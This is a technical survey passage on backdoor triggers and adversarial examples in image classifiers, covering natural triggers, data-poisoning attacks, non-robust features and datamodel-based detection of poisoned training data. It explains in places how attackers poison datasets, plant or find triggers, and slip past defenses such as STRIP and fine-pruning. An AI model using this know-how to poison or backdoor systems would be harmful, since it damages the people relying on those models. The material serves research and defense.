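Objects that often appear together in photographs might give rise to natural triggers. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that appear beside many others. They built a network linking objects by the number of pictures they share, then picked out the best-connected objects. In ImageNet, jeans appear with clogs, mopeds and toy poodles; chain-link fences with tigers and baseball players; and doormats with beagles and guinea pigs.

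These objects became triggers only after the researchers changed labels, although the title suggests that they are natural triggers. To make jeans a trigger, the researchers took the pictures in which jeans appear beside another object and gave them all the same wrong label, the target label. Models trained on Open Images sets relabelled in this way gave the target label for 68% of pictures with the trigger object, compared with 0% without the relabelling.

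Wenger and colleagues found ready-made material for a dirty-label attack, so an attacker needn't photograph thousands of objects. The 0% result shows that an object can be common in a dataset and appear beside many classes without pushing a clean model towards the class an attacker chooses. It doesn't prove that jeans have no influence on a clean model, because the target was a class the researchers had picked, not one that jeans might naturally suggest.

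### Triggers that are real evidence

Some natural triggers are good evidence for the class they trigger, as antlers are for deer. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes, half of the deer have visible antlers, and one picture in 1,000 from the other classes shows antlers too. A picture with antlers then shows a deer with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 9 × 0.001), or about 98%. A model that ignored antlers would be less accurate. When somebody pastes antlers on a frog and the model classifies it as a deer, the model has given the antlers more weight than the rest of the frog. Similarly, the words in the trigger "compelling refreshing refreshing" do suggest a favourable review, but a person sees that the sentence after them is unfavourable.

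Grass in the background is also evidence of a cow, but only as long as cows stay on grass. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) found harmful spurious features of this kind in ImageNet, and reports that the feature without the object was enough to make a classifier predict the class. The American programme's researchers describe how somebody might exploit such a feature. A model that identifies buildings from the air may learn that a soccer field indicates a school, because military bases seldom have one. An army could then disguise a base by building a soccer field on it.

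The same researchers looked for such weaknesses in a classifier trained on more than a million satellite images. Its error rate on military facilities differed by 14.3 standard errors for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. They had tried many time windows and kept the most extreme, but luck alone would not produce a gap that large. The hour itself may not be the cause. The researchers did not change the lighting in any picture, so pictures from that hour may differ in some other way, such as which countries they show. They also counted errors of every kind, so the result does not give an attacker a way to choose the model's answer.

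The VGG16 patch is harder to classify. The usual test is how much more often a pattern occurs in pictures of the class than in other pictures, but this exact arrangement of 484 calculated pixels probably occurs in neither, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. The patch must work because, as the model processes it, it resembles things that do occur. Tao and colleagues suspect that models trained on the same data learn the same low-level spurious features, and that the triggers exploit these. The word "tomatoes" could work because of such a resemblance or because it is more frequent in one class. Reviewers might use it mostly when a film is bad, perhaps because of the website Rotten Tomatoes, and a count of the training reviews would settle it.

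Some natural triggers, such as the antlers, are features of the class, but a clean model can also respond very strongly to something that no person would call a feature of the class, such as the patch.

### How natural triggers respond to defenses

If natural and planted triggers worked identically inside a model, a defense that works against one should work against the other. Tao and colleagues tested several defenses, including STRIP, which blends each incoming picture with many clean ones and checks whether the model's answer changes. A planted trigger tends to survive the blending, so the answer stays unusually constant. Natural triggers mostly did not have this effect, and STRIP missed fewer than 20% of patch triggers on only three of 20 ImageNet models. Another defense, fine-pruning, removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, and it hardly affected natural triggers.

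Tao and colleagues propose that natural triggers use features the model learned for its ordinary work. The pruning result fits this explanation well, because removing neurons that clean pictures don't use would leave those features intact. The blending result may have a simpler explanation. The search looked for patterns that work on whole pictures and did not reward patterns that survive blending, so these triggers may be weaker than planted ones without differing in kind.

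Retraining had more effect. Tao and colleagues repeatedly generated natural triggers and trained the model to give the correct answer despite them. They then searched the retrained model for new triggers. The table shows the success rates for each type of trigger on one CIFAR-10 model.

| | Original | Retrained against patches | Retrained against style changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
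| Fixed patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Patch that varies with the image | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Half of another picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Photo filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0% |
| Sunrise style | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

In Tao and colleagues' experiments, retraining against patches lowered accuracy by 2.03 percentage points, and a patch still worked on more than a quarter of the images afterwards. These results are less favourable than their claim that retraining can remove the triggers while lowering accuracy by less than 2%. Each of the two versions of retraining helped mainly against the kind of trigger it used, and neither had any effect on the half-picture triggers. To protect against every kind of trigger, an owner would have to know all the kinds in advance.

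### Choosing a trigger and finding one

Tao and colleagues say natural triggers are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both. This is true once the attacker has a working trigger, but the attacker gets the two kinds in different ways.

An attacker who plants a trigger chooses both the pattern and the answer it produces before the victim trains the model. This requires some influence over the training, but the attacker never needs to see the finished model. An attacker who searches for a natural trigger needs no influence over training. In Tao and colleagues' scenario, this attacker has a copy of the model and a small number of images, and must accept whatever pattern the search returns. The search may also fail for the answer the attacker wants. Tao and colleagues, for instance, found no working frequency trigger for two of the five pairs of classes they tried.

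Which attack is more dangerous therefore depends on the model. Anyone can download VGG16 and search it for triggers, so an attacker would gain little by planting one. If a company keeps its model private but trains it on pictures from the web, an attacker can't search the model but may be able to upload poisoned pictures. Searching can still threaten a private model, because many of Tao and colleagues' triggers also worked on models they had not searched. An attacker who knows what data the company used could train a substitute model and search that, or use Mandal and colleagues' patterns, which require only the dataset.

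An attacker can also keep a planted trigger secret, whereas a defender can search a model for natural triggers in the same way as an attacker. But a defender who finds the poisoned examples can remove the planted trigger by deleting them and retraining. For a natural trigger, the defender has only ordinary data to delete, and a new model trained on that data will probably have similar weaknesses. Natural triggers also complicate the search for planted ones, because a scanner that finds a working trigger in a clean model may raise a false alarm.

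### Universal adversarial perturbations

Researchers already knew of a weakness in clean models that closely resembles a natural trigger. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small change, v, that makes a model misclassify most of the images to which someone adds it:

f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for most x, with no pixel value changed by more than ε.

Mandal and colleagues credit Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with showing that a single universal perturbation can affect many images and carry over between network designs. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that triggers resemble these perturbations but point to two differences. A universal perturbation has to be nearly invisible, whereas a trigger can be visible as long as people still recognise the picture. A trigger also has to produce a particular answer, while a universal perturbation only has to produce a wrong one.

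Neither difference matters much. Tao and colleagues' definition allows a trigger that changes every pixel by a limited amount, and some of the planted attacks they study work that way. A universal perturbation aimed at one class would therefore count as a natural trigger. The patch on VGG16 comes from the same sort of calculation, but with a limit on how many pixels may change instead of how much each may change. Much of what Tao and colleagues found is thus a known weakness of image classifiers, extended to more kinds of change and aimed at a target class.

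They do have evidence that standard protection against adversarial perturbations is not enough. They tested five ImageNet models trained on perturbed images, a method called adversarial training. With weaker versions of this training, the search still found patches within the size limit that worked more than 70% of the time. With the strongest version, it needed a patch larger than the limit, but that model classified only 56.13% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.80% for an ordinary model. Results for style changes were erratic, with a success rate that fell to 20% at one strength of training but was 60% at a greater strength.

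This doesn't show that natural triggers differ in nature from adversarial perturbations, because the training covered only small changes. The strongest version allowed a total change of up to 5, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all colour values. If colour values run from 0 to 1, and a 22 × 22 patch changes each of its 1,452 values by 0.5, the total is about 19. A model that resists changes of up to 5 may have no protection against one almost four times as large.

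## Triggers and the non-robust features behind adversarial examples

Universal perturbations are one kind of adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that models make these mistakes because they use real but fragile patterns in ordinary photographs. Most researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as aberrations, caused by the vast number of possible images or by chance patterns in a limited training set. Khaddaj and colleagues later made an argument about triggers similar to Ilyas and Santurkar's. In both cases, the model has learned a pattern that is in the training data but that people don't want it to use.

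### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues consider a choice between two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1. They allow a feature f to be any function that turns an input into a number, so it can express how furry an image is as well as whether a red square is present. They shift and scale every feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is then ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

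E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature points to the correct class and negative when it points to the wrong one. A feature that always equals the label has a usefulness of 1, and a feature unrelated to the label has a usefulness of 0.

For robust usefulness, an adversary may add any change δ from a permitted set Δ, such as all changes too small for a person to see, and picks the worst one for each input. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

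E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.3. If the permitted changes can move the feature's value by at most 0.1, its robust usefulness is at least 0.2, so it still helps under attack. If they can move the value by 0.5 in either direction on every image, its robust usefulness is −0.2, and under attack the feature points to the wrong class on average. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature like the one in the second case a useful, non-robust feature.

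Ordinary training favors features that predict the label, whether or not they would survive an attack. It gives no preference to a tail or a pair of ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well. Adversarial training measures the model's loss after the worst permitted change to the input, which makes the model less likely to rely on the texture.

### Two experiments

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to strip CIFAR-10 of its non-robust features. Nobody has a list of these features to delete, so the researchers used an adversarially trained model, which should rely mainly on robust ones. For each training image x, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the model's last internal layer, g, responded to the result x_r much as it did to x:

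minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ over x_r.

The new image kept the label of x. The researchers had picked the starting image without regard to that label, so whatever remained of the starting image had no systematic link to the label.

They then trained a new model on these images in the ordinary way. It was accurate on clean test images and kept some of its accuracy under attack. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the adversarially trained one. The resulting images again produced an accurate model, but it had almost no resistance to attack, so changing only the training data had made a model more robust. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, quote scores of 0.854 for the robust images and 0.823 for the control images, so the two sets were about equally good for learning to classify clean photographs.

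Researchers disagree about how much training on robust images protects a model from adversarial examples. Li and colleagues trained models on their own robust images and tested them with AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks. One model classified 18.9% of the attacked images correctly, and the figure was 12.4% in a test with a different limit on how much the images could be changed. They conclude that the training data is only one source of models' vulnerability to these attacks.

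Ilyas and colleagues' other experiment kept the non-robust features and made everything else misleading. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary model assigned it to some other class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks like unaltered pictures with wrong labels. In one version they chose each target class at random, and in the other they gave all pictures of one class the same wrong label. They trained new models on these sets and tested them on clean, correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet.

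| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed and relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed and relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the more striking result, an accuracy of 43.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images, where random guessing would score 10%. If every cat in the training set is labeled "dog", a model that learned from the visible shapes would classify clean cats as dogs and score close to zero. A model can reach 43.7% only if the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in clean photographs of the target class.

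This would explain why adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, because two models trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images relabelled by the fixed rule. The original model's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

### Leaks, bugs and shortcuts

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed a flaw in the version with random labels. A small perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly without reversing it. Because random relabelling leaves the visible features unrelated to the labels, even a slight shift towards the new label gives a model something to learn. Goh estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*,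 answer that the fixed rule prevents this, because the visible features then point firmly to the wrong class and a small shift can't reverse that. The lower figures under the fixed rule, 43.7% and 64.4%, are therefore better evidence for non-robust features.

A different objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built adversarial examples that contain no useful features at all. The standard method changes an image step by step in whatever direction moves a model f towards the target class. Nakkiran added a requirement that ten other models, which he had trained from different random starting points, should keep giving the correct answer. His method reduces

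L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, correct class),

where L is the loss and the fᵢ are the ten other models. A pattern that really occurs in the target class should sway the other models too, so the added term pushes the search away from it.

These examples changed no colour value by more than 8/255 of its range. They fooled f 98.6% of the time but a newly trained model only 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for the standard method. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment. A model trained on standard adversarial examples scored 23.7% on clean images, while one trained on his examples scored 2.5%. His perturbations exploited flaws in one model and contained nothing another model could learn.

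He also showed that a model can be fragile when its data has no fragile patterns. His images were all black or all white, apart from some noise, and 10% of them had the wrong label. A simple rule could separate the two kinds even after changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. He trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then changed the network's answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training early avoided the problem.

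Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, which would mean that fixing the flaws in models is not enough. Nakkiran's experiments don't contradict that claim, but they cast doubt on how much models prefer non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues report that models in their fixed-rule experiment learned more from the perturbations than from the visible shapes. In Nakkiran's run with the standard method, the new model gave the answer taught by the perturbations for 23.7% of clean images and the answer taught by the shapes for 40.4%. When he limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each value, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%, so the preference evidently depends on the kind of perturbation.

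Nakkiran considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature empty because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all real images and differs only on perturbed ones. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, notes that adding a fragile but useless term to a robust feature also produces something that meets the definition. Engstrom and colleagues reply that their experiments rule out such features as the explanation. A perturbation would reverse only the useless term, and a model trained on the relabelled images would learn nothing that helps on clean ones. The experiments therefore support the idea of useful non-robust features better than the formal definition does.

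More recent papers have mostly refined this picture. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) takes up Nakkiran's distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly use non-robust features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea of non-robust features to medical images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) names a third explanation in its title. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has separate directions for, so the features interfere with each other. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a model drop non-robust features because an attacker can flip them, which raises the loss, and because their interference with other features is very harmful. The interference explanation concerns how a network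 stores features, so it is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account of where the features come from.

#### Useful for which kind of training?

Li and colleagues doubt that non-robust features should be called useful. They point out that a meaningless backdoor pattern can also produce the desired classification, and argue that a truly useful feature should help under several training methods. They compared ordinary training on labelled images with three methods that use no labels: matching two altered versions of the same picture, filling in hidden parts, and removing added noise. After each of these three, they trained a simple classifier on what the network had learned.

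Li and colleagues divided each score by the score the same method achieved with the original images, and took the worst result across the methods. For CIFAR-10, the worst result was 0.791 with the robust images and 0.307 with the non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one method, rather like a backdoor pattern.

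This shows that the other methods mostly fail to pick up these features. It doesn't show that the features fail to predict labels, which is how Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness and what they tested on clean images. A method trained without labels is unlikely to keep a faint texture just because it goes with "cat". Li and colleagues also did not train on triggers. A network trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures might well learn a solid red square, so their test would not necessarily group triggers with non-robust features.

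### What a trigger is worth on clean data

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, because people choose which changes to an image ought not to matter. People also decide that the red square ought not to matter, while ordinary training treats it as one more way to predict "airplane". People may not be completely blind to non-robust features, though. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, they did much better than chance.

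Most planted triggers also count as features under Nakkiran's distinction between features and bugs. A second model trained from scratch on the same poisoned images will learn the red square too. A backdoor that an attacker writes directly into one model's weights is closer to a bug, since no pattern in the training data supports it.

But a non-robust feature helps a model classify fresh, clean images, and a planted trigger usually doesn't. Ilyas and colleagues' definition makes it possible to calculate this difference. Suppose that half of the training examples have the label +1 and half −1, and that a fraction p of all examples carry the trigger, every one of them labelled +1. Let φ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. Its average is p and its variance is p(1 − p), so the scaled feature is

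f = (φ − p) / √(p(1 − p)).

Because the labels are balanced, E[y] = 0. The product y · φ is 1 on the examples with the trigger and 0 on the others, so E[y · φ] = p. The usefulness of the trigger in the training data is therefore

E[y · f] = p / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p / (1 − p)).

At p = 1%, the trigger's usefulness is about 0.10. A yes-or-no feature that is present in half of the pictures and predicts the label correctly 55% of the time would have the same usefulness. The trigger instead gives no information about 99% of the examples and predicts the label correctly on all the rest. Usefulness is an average over the whole dataset, while strength measures how training on one example with the feature affects the others that have it.

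The trigger never appears in clean data, so f has the same value for every image. Since the labels are balanced, the usefulness of f is 0. If an attacker pastes the trigger on 1% of the images, choosing only images labeled −1, the usefulness of f becomes −0.10.

A defender with a trusted collection of clean images could look for this drop. If 1% of honest images contained the square, a trusted collection of 1,024 images would include about ten of them, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 30,000. But the defender would need to know which pattern to look for, and the trusted images would have to come from the same source as the honest part of the training set. The defender can't detect the drop from the training set alone, for the reasons the cats in hats illustrate.

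The difference applies more to planted triggers than to natural ones such as antlers, which remain useful for recognizing deer in new photographs. Non-robust features, for their part, are useful only on average. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained models outperform standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to non-robust features. Usefulness on clean data therefore distinguishes the red square from a faint texture, but not every trigger from every natural feature.

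### A solid patch is a robust feature

Triggers and non-robust features also respond differently to small changes. Suppose an adversary may change each colour value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. Changes this small can't hide a solid red square or create one. A test for the square gives the same answer before and after the change, so the square's robust usefulness equals its usefulness, about 0.10 in the example. The square is therefore a robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

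A limit on the total change gives the same result. Ilyas and colleagues changed each of their relabelled CIFAR-10 images by at most 0.5 in L2 norm, the same measure as for the VGG16 patch. Suppose a 3 × 3 pixel square differs from its background by the full range in each of its 27 colour values. To fade it halfway into the background, an adversary would have to change each value by 0.5, which is a change of about 2.6 in L2 norm.

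Turner and colleagues also used a fainter, less sturdy version of their trigger, which changed the pixels in the corners of the image by only 16 out of 255. An adversary who may change each value by 8 can weaken this trigger to 8, or add a pattern of strength 8 to a clean image. The triggered image and the clean one could then look the same, so no test could reliably tell them apart. The faint trigger still worked when the attacker had poisoned 300 or more images of the target class. In most cases, using the full-strength pattern on the trained model then raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

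Whether a trigger counts as robust therefore depends on the trigger and on which changes the adversary is allowed to make. If the adversary could instead repaint any small region completely, it could easily remove or add the red square, which would then count as a non-robust feature.

#### A trade-off with backdoor robustness

If adversarial training suppresses faint textures and leaves solid patches alone, it could make a model depend more on patches. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found such an effect in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*. In their experiments, making networks more robust to adversarial examples also made them more vulnerable to backdoor attacks.

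The trade-off may depend on which features a model uses. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-reviewer suggested that robust models rely on different features from ordinary ones, and so pick up triggers more readily when the poisoned images have correct labels. An ordinary model can recognise an airplane by its shape and by many faint textures. An adversarially trained model can no longer use most of those textures, so it relies more on a solid patch that appears only on airplanes. Another reviewer objected that Weng and colleagues gave only experiments and qualitative explanations for the trade-off. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites their work and several other experiments to support the observation that defending against certain adversarial attacks may increase vulnerability to backdoors.

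*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* found that the result also depends on the type and size of the perturbations used in training, and that the usual ones protect only against certain trigger patterns. Training on spatial adversarial examples gave notable protection against common patch triggers. We would expect this if robustness always means robustness to a particular set of changes. It also means that the trade-off does not always hold.

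### Perturbations as poison

Nakkiran noticed that Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment can be turned into an attack on training data. In the experiment, a model trained on images perturbed towards another class and labelled with that class classified 43.7% of clean images correctly. If an attacker perturbs the images in the same way but keeps their original, correct labels, a model should learn to connect the features of one class with the name of another. Nakkiran inferred from the original result that the attack would make a model swap labels as intended on 43.7% of clean images.

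Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) carried out attacks of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They perturbed every training image in CIFAR-10 by at most 8/255 per colour value and kept the labels. A model trained on these images classified 6.25% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.56% for a model trained on unaltered images. Random noise of the same size reduced accuracy only to 90.52%, so the content of the perturbations mattered.

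The poisoned model reached 99.99% accuracy on its training set but only 6.16% on the unperturbed versions of the same images. When Fowl and colleagues perturbed images of dogs towards "cat", the resulting model classified clean cats as dogs. When they also relabelled the perturbed images with the perturbations' target classes, accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. This supports Ilyas and colleagues' view that the perturbations contain real features of the target class.

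Fowl and colleagues' attack ruins the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it is not a backdoor attack. The attacker doesn't need to add anything to the test images, because a clean photograph of a cat already contains the features that the model has learned to classify as "dog".

For the same reason, the attack needs far more poisoned data than a backdoor does. When 80% of the training images were clean, the model's accuracy was 93.65%, compared with 93.90% for a model trained on the clean images alone. Clean cat images contain the same features as the perturbed dogs and are labeled "cat", so they contradict the poisoned examples. No clean images contain the red square, so nothing contradicts the 500 examples that link it to "airplane". A trigger therefore takes fewer examples to plant if its pattern is rare in clean data.

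Adversarial training raised accuracy on one version of Fowl and colleagues' poisoned data to 83.01%, much more than any other defense they tried, but it made Weng and colleagues' networks more vulnerable to backdoors. The two findings are compatible because adversarial training teaches a model to ignore small changes, such as those in Fowl and colleagues' poison, but does not cover changes as large as a patch.

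#### Why a useful trigger can still fail

Turner and colleagues used perturbations to make a clean-label trigger work. Their attack shows that usefulness alone doesn't determine whether a model learns a feature. The formula for usefulness, √(p / (1 − p)), depends only on how many examples carry the trigger and on all of them having the target label, so it gives the same value whether the attacker changed the labels or chose images that already had that label. Yet at the same share of poisoned examples, Khaddaj and colleagues' dirty-label attacks worked far more often than their clean-label attack without perturbations.

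A feature's usefulness doesn't depend on whether other features already predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues use a simplified loss in which every useful feature helps. Turner and colleagues explain that with standard losses, training responds more to images the model gets wrong. The model therefore learns more about the square from an airplane that is hard to recognise than from an easy one.

Turner and colleagues checked this by tracking the loss on the poisoned images during training. The loss was as low as on clean images or lower when the trigger was present, but stayed high throughout when it was absent, so the model was relying heavily on the trigger for those images. When they poisoned every image of the target class, the model relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified all clean images of that class.

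They also replaced the perturbations with random noise. A little noise made the attack more effective, because the images became harder to classify but kept some of their features. A lot of noise made it less effective, which fits their explanation of why washed-out images work less well than perturbed ones.

These perturbations included some robust features. Turner and colleagues calculated them against adversarially trained models, because large perturbations calculated this way are more likely to look like a real class to a person. The experiment shows that conflicting features, whether visible or invisible, push a model towards relying on the trigger.

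#### Triggers as bait for adversarial attacks

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) has the defender plant the triggers, using backdoor poisoning to build "trapdoors" into a model, one or more for each label that needs protection. An attacker who later searches for an adversarial perturbation should tend to find a trapdoor, because it offers an easy way to change the model's answer. The defender, who knows the trapdoors, can check inputs for signs of them. In the experiments, trapdoors had little effect on ordinary accuracy and allowed the defender to detect a range of strong attacks. The researchers later worked with an outside collaborator to design attacks that exploit weaknesses in the trapdoors, and these attacks weakened the defense.

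The experiment suggests that a search for adversarial examples finds planted and natural weaknesses in the same way, by following whatever changes the model's answer most easily. It also complicates the idea that a solid patch is robust, because although the patch survives small changes, the model's response to it is fragile if a small perturbation elsewhere can set off that response. The overlap has limits, since an attacker can design a backdoor that such a search will not find, for instance by using cryptography.

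## Measuring a feature's strength and removing the strongest one

Turner and colleagues' clean-label attacks showed that a trigger can help predict the label without the model relying on it much. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore measure a feature's strength directly, by how much the model relies on it. They build their detector on the assumption that a planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

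### Support, output and strength

Φ(S) is the support of a feature φ in a training set S. S has n examples, and p of them are in Φ(S). If a model trains on a subset S′ of S, its margin on an example z is its raw score for z's label minus its highest raw score for any other label. The margin is positive when the model gives the example its training label. For a horse with a red square, that label is "airplane", so a high margin means the attack is working.

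Khaddaj and colleagues define the output function of the feature as

g(k) = the average margin on z,

where z ranges over the examples in Φ(S), and S′ over random subsets that contain exactly k examples with the feature and leave out z itself. Without this last condition, a model could do well on z simply by memorising it. The strength of the feature at k is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Suppose five training images carry the red square. For each of them, the model can learn from at most four others. The margins might look like this:

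| Other images with the square, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin, g(k) | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strength, s(k) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |

The first image with the square shifts the margin by 2.0 and the fourth adds nothing, because by then the model has learned the trigger. A feature's strength depends on how many examples with that feature are already in the training set. It also varies between natural features. Khaddaj and colleagues expect one more photograph of a rare dog breed to improve a model's accuracy on that breed quickly, and one more picture with sky or grass to make little difference.

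Khaddaj and colleagues measured the function for the red square by training 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. The more poisoned images a half contained, the higher the margin on other images with the square, while the margin on clean images did not change. Each image contributes very little, and a graph in the published version shows strengths of about 0.01 or less.

If 500 images carry the square, almost every random half will contain between 215 and 285 of them, so the models provide information about g near k = 250 but not near zero.

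### The strongest-feature assumption

Let α be the share of the training set in each random subset, so that a subset contains about αp examples with the feature. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that for some positive gap δ,

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_φ(αp) + δ

for every other feature φ that also has a support of p examples.

They give two reasons for this assumption. First, if the attack works, g must be low when no poisoned examples are present and high when all of them are, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. Second, if some other feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to look for the planted one first. The assumption is hard for an attacker to violate without weakening the attack, unlike an assumption about the trigger's size or shape.

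The first reason does not fully support the assumption, because a steep rise somewhere between 0 and p may not be at αp, the only point where the method measures strength. In the five-image example, the strength is 2.0 at k = 0 but zero at k = 3.

The second reason also has a gap, because the strongest natural feature may be a poor trigger. Strength measures how well examples with a feature help the model label other training examples with the same feature, but a trigger has to change the model's answer for pictures of something else. Photographs of a rare dog breed help a model recognise more dogs of that breed, but the breed can't be added to a picture of a truck. In a dirty-label attack, the two abilities are nearly the same, because the poisoned images are themselves pictures of something other than their label.

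### Datamodels

To find the strongest feature, a defender needs the strength of every candidate, including triggers nobody has thought of. Measuring them one at a time is impossible, so Khaddaj and colleagues use a tool that covers them all at once. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, showed that a simple formula can predict what a neural network will do from a list of the examples it trained on. For a chosen image z, the formula is

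margin on z ≈ θ₀ + the sum of w_z[i] over all examples i in S′.

Each training example i has one weight, w_z[i], which measures how much including i in the training set raises or lowers the margin on z. The formula does not use the images' content. To find the weights, the researchers train many models on random subsets, record each model's margin on z, and fit the weights by regression, with a penalty that pushes most of them towards zero. They use the same models for every z, except that when z is itself a training image, they use only the models trained without it.

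Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, taking 17 seconds per model on one processor. On new random halves, the margins predicted by a plain sum had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins. There was little reason to expect such a close match, because training a network involves hundreds of steps that interact in complicated ways. The actual margins were averages over 100 models trained on the same half, so the sum predicts the average result of training rather than the result for a single model.

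The weights also predicted the effect of removing particular images, with a correlation of 0.96. The largest weights mostly belong to images that resemble z, and they are positive for images from the same class and negative for images from other classes. For around half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images made models misclassify the test image on average. Groups of natural images can therefore strongly affect a prediction too, and the planted trigger has to be stronger than all of them.

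#### From weights to strength

Khaddaj and colleagues' Lemma 1 connects these weights to strength. Suppose a random subset has αn examples, k of them with the feature. Each of the p examples with the feature then has a probability of k/p of being in the subset, and each of the other n − p examples has a probability of (αn − k)/(n − p). Raising k by one while keeping the size of the subset fixed increases the first probability by 1/p and reduces the second by 1/(n − p). Because the predicted margin is a sum of weights, it changes by

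(average weight of the examples with the feature) − (average weight of the examples without it).

The estimated strength is the average of this difference over every z in the support. If poisoned images have an average weight of 0.010 for one another, and clean images have an average weight of 0.001 for poisoned images, the trigger's estimated strength is 0.009.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this estimate is wrong by at most C · ε^½ · n^¼, where C is a constant and ε is a limit on the datamodels' mean squared error. The factor n^¼ appears because ε limits the average error over all subsets, while strength concerns only subsets with exactly αp examples of the feature. These may make up as few as about one in √n subsets, so the mean squared error among them could be about √n times ε. Taking the square root gives the factor n^¼, which is about 15 for CIFAR-10.

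They also checked the estimates of the trigger's strength against direct measurements. The two agreed closely for poisoned images. For clean images, they report in an appendix that there was no noticeable correlation, as one would expect if the trigger has no real effect on them.

### Searching for the poisoned examples

The datamodels of all n training examples form an n × n table W, whose column for z holds the weights w_z. For CIFAR-10, this table has 2.5 billion entries. If the trigger is strong, the entries whose row and column both belong to poisoned images should be unusually large, because training on one poisoned image improves the model's predictions on the others.

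Mark a group of p examples with a list v that contains a 1 for each member and a 0 for everything else. Apart from a constant factor, the group's estimated strength is

vᵀ(W − D)v,

where D is zero except on its diagonal, which holds p/n times the total of each column of W. This correction stops the search from favouring images that benefit from almost any extra training data. The strongest feature with a support of size p is then the choice of p rows, and the same p columns, whose entries have the largest sum. Computer scientists know this as a maximum-sum submatrix problem.

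The problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. A commercial solver needed several days for a single instance, and a defender doesn't know p in the first place. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore use an approximate search:

1. Pick a group size k from ten options: 10, 20, 40 and so on, doubling up to 5,120.
2. Start with a random group of that size.
3. Consider every swap of one member for one non-member, and make the swap that raises the sum most.
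4. Repeat until no swap raises the sum, and record the final group.
5. Do this 1,000 times for each size.

An example gets 1/k points each time it is in a final group of size k. The points for each size total 1,000, so the large groups do not outweigh the small ones. An example in all 10,000 final groups would score just under 200. The defender then removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

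### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

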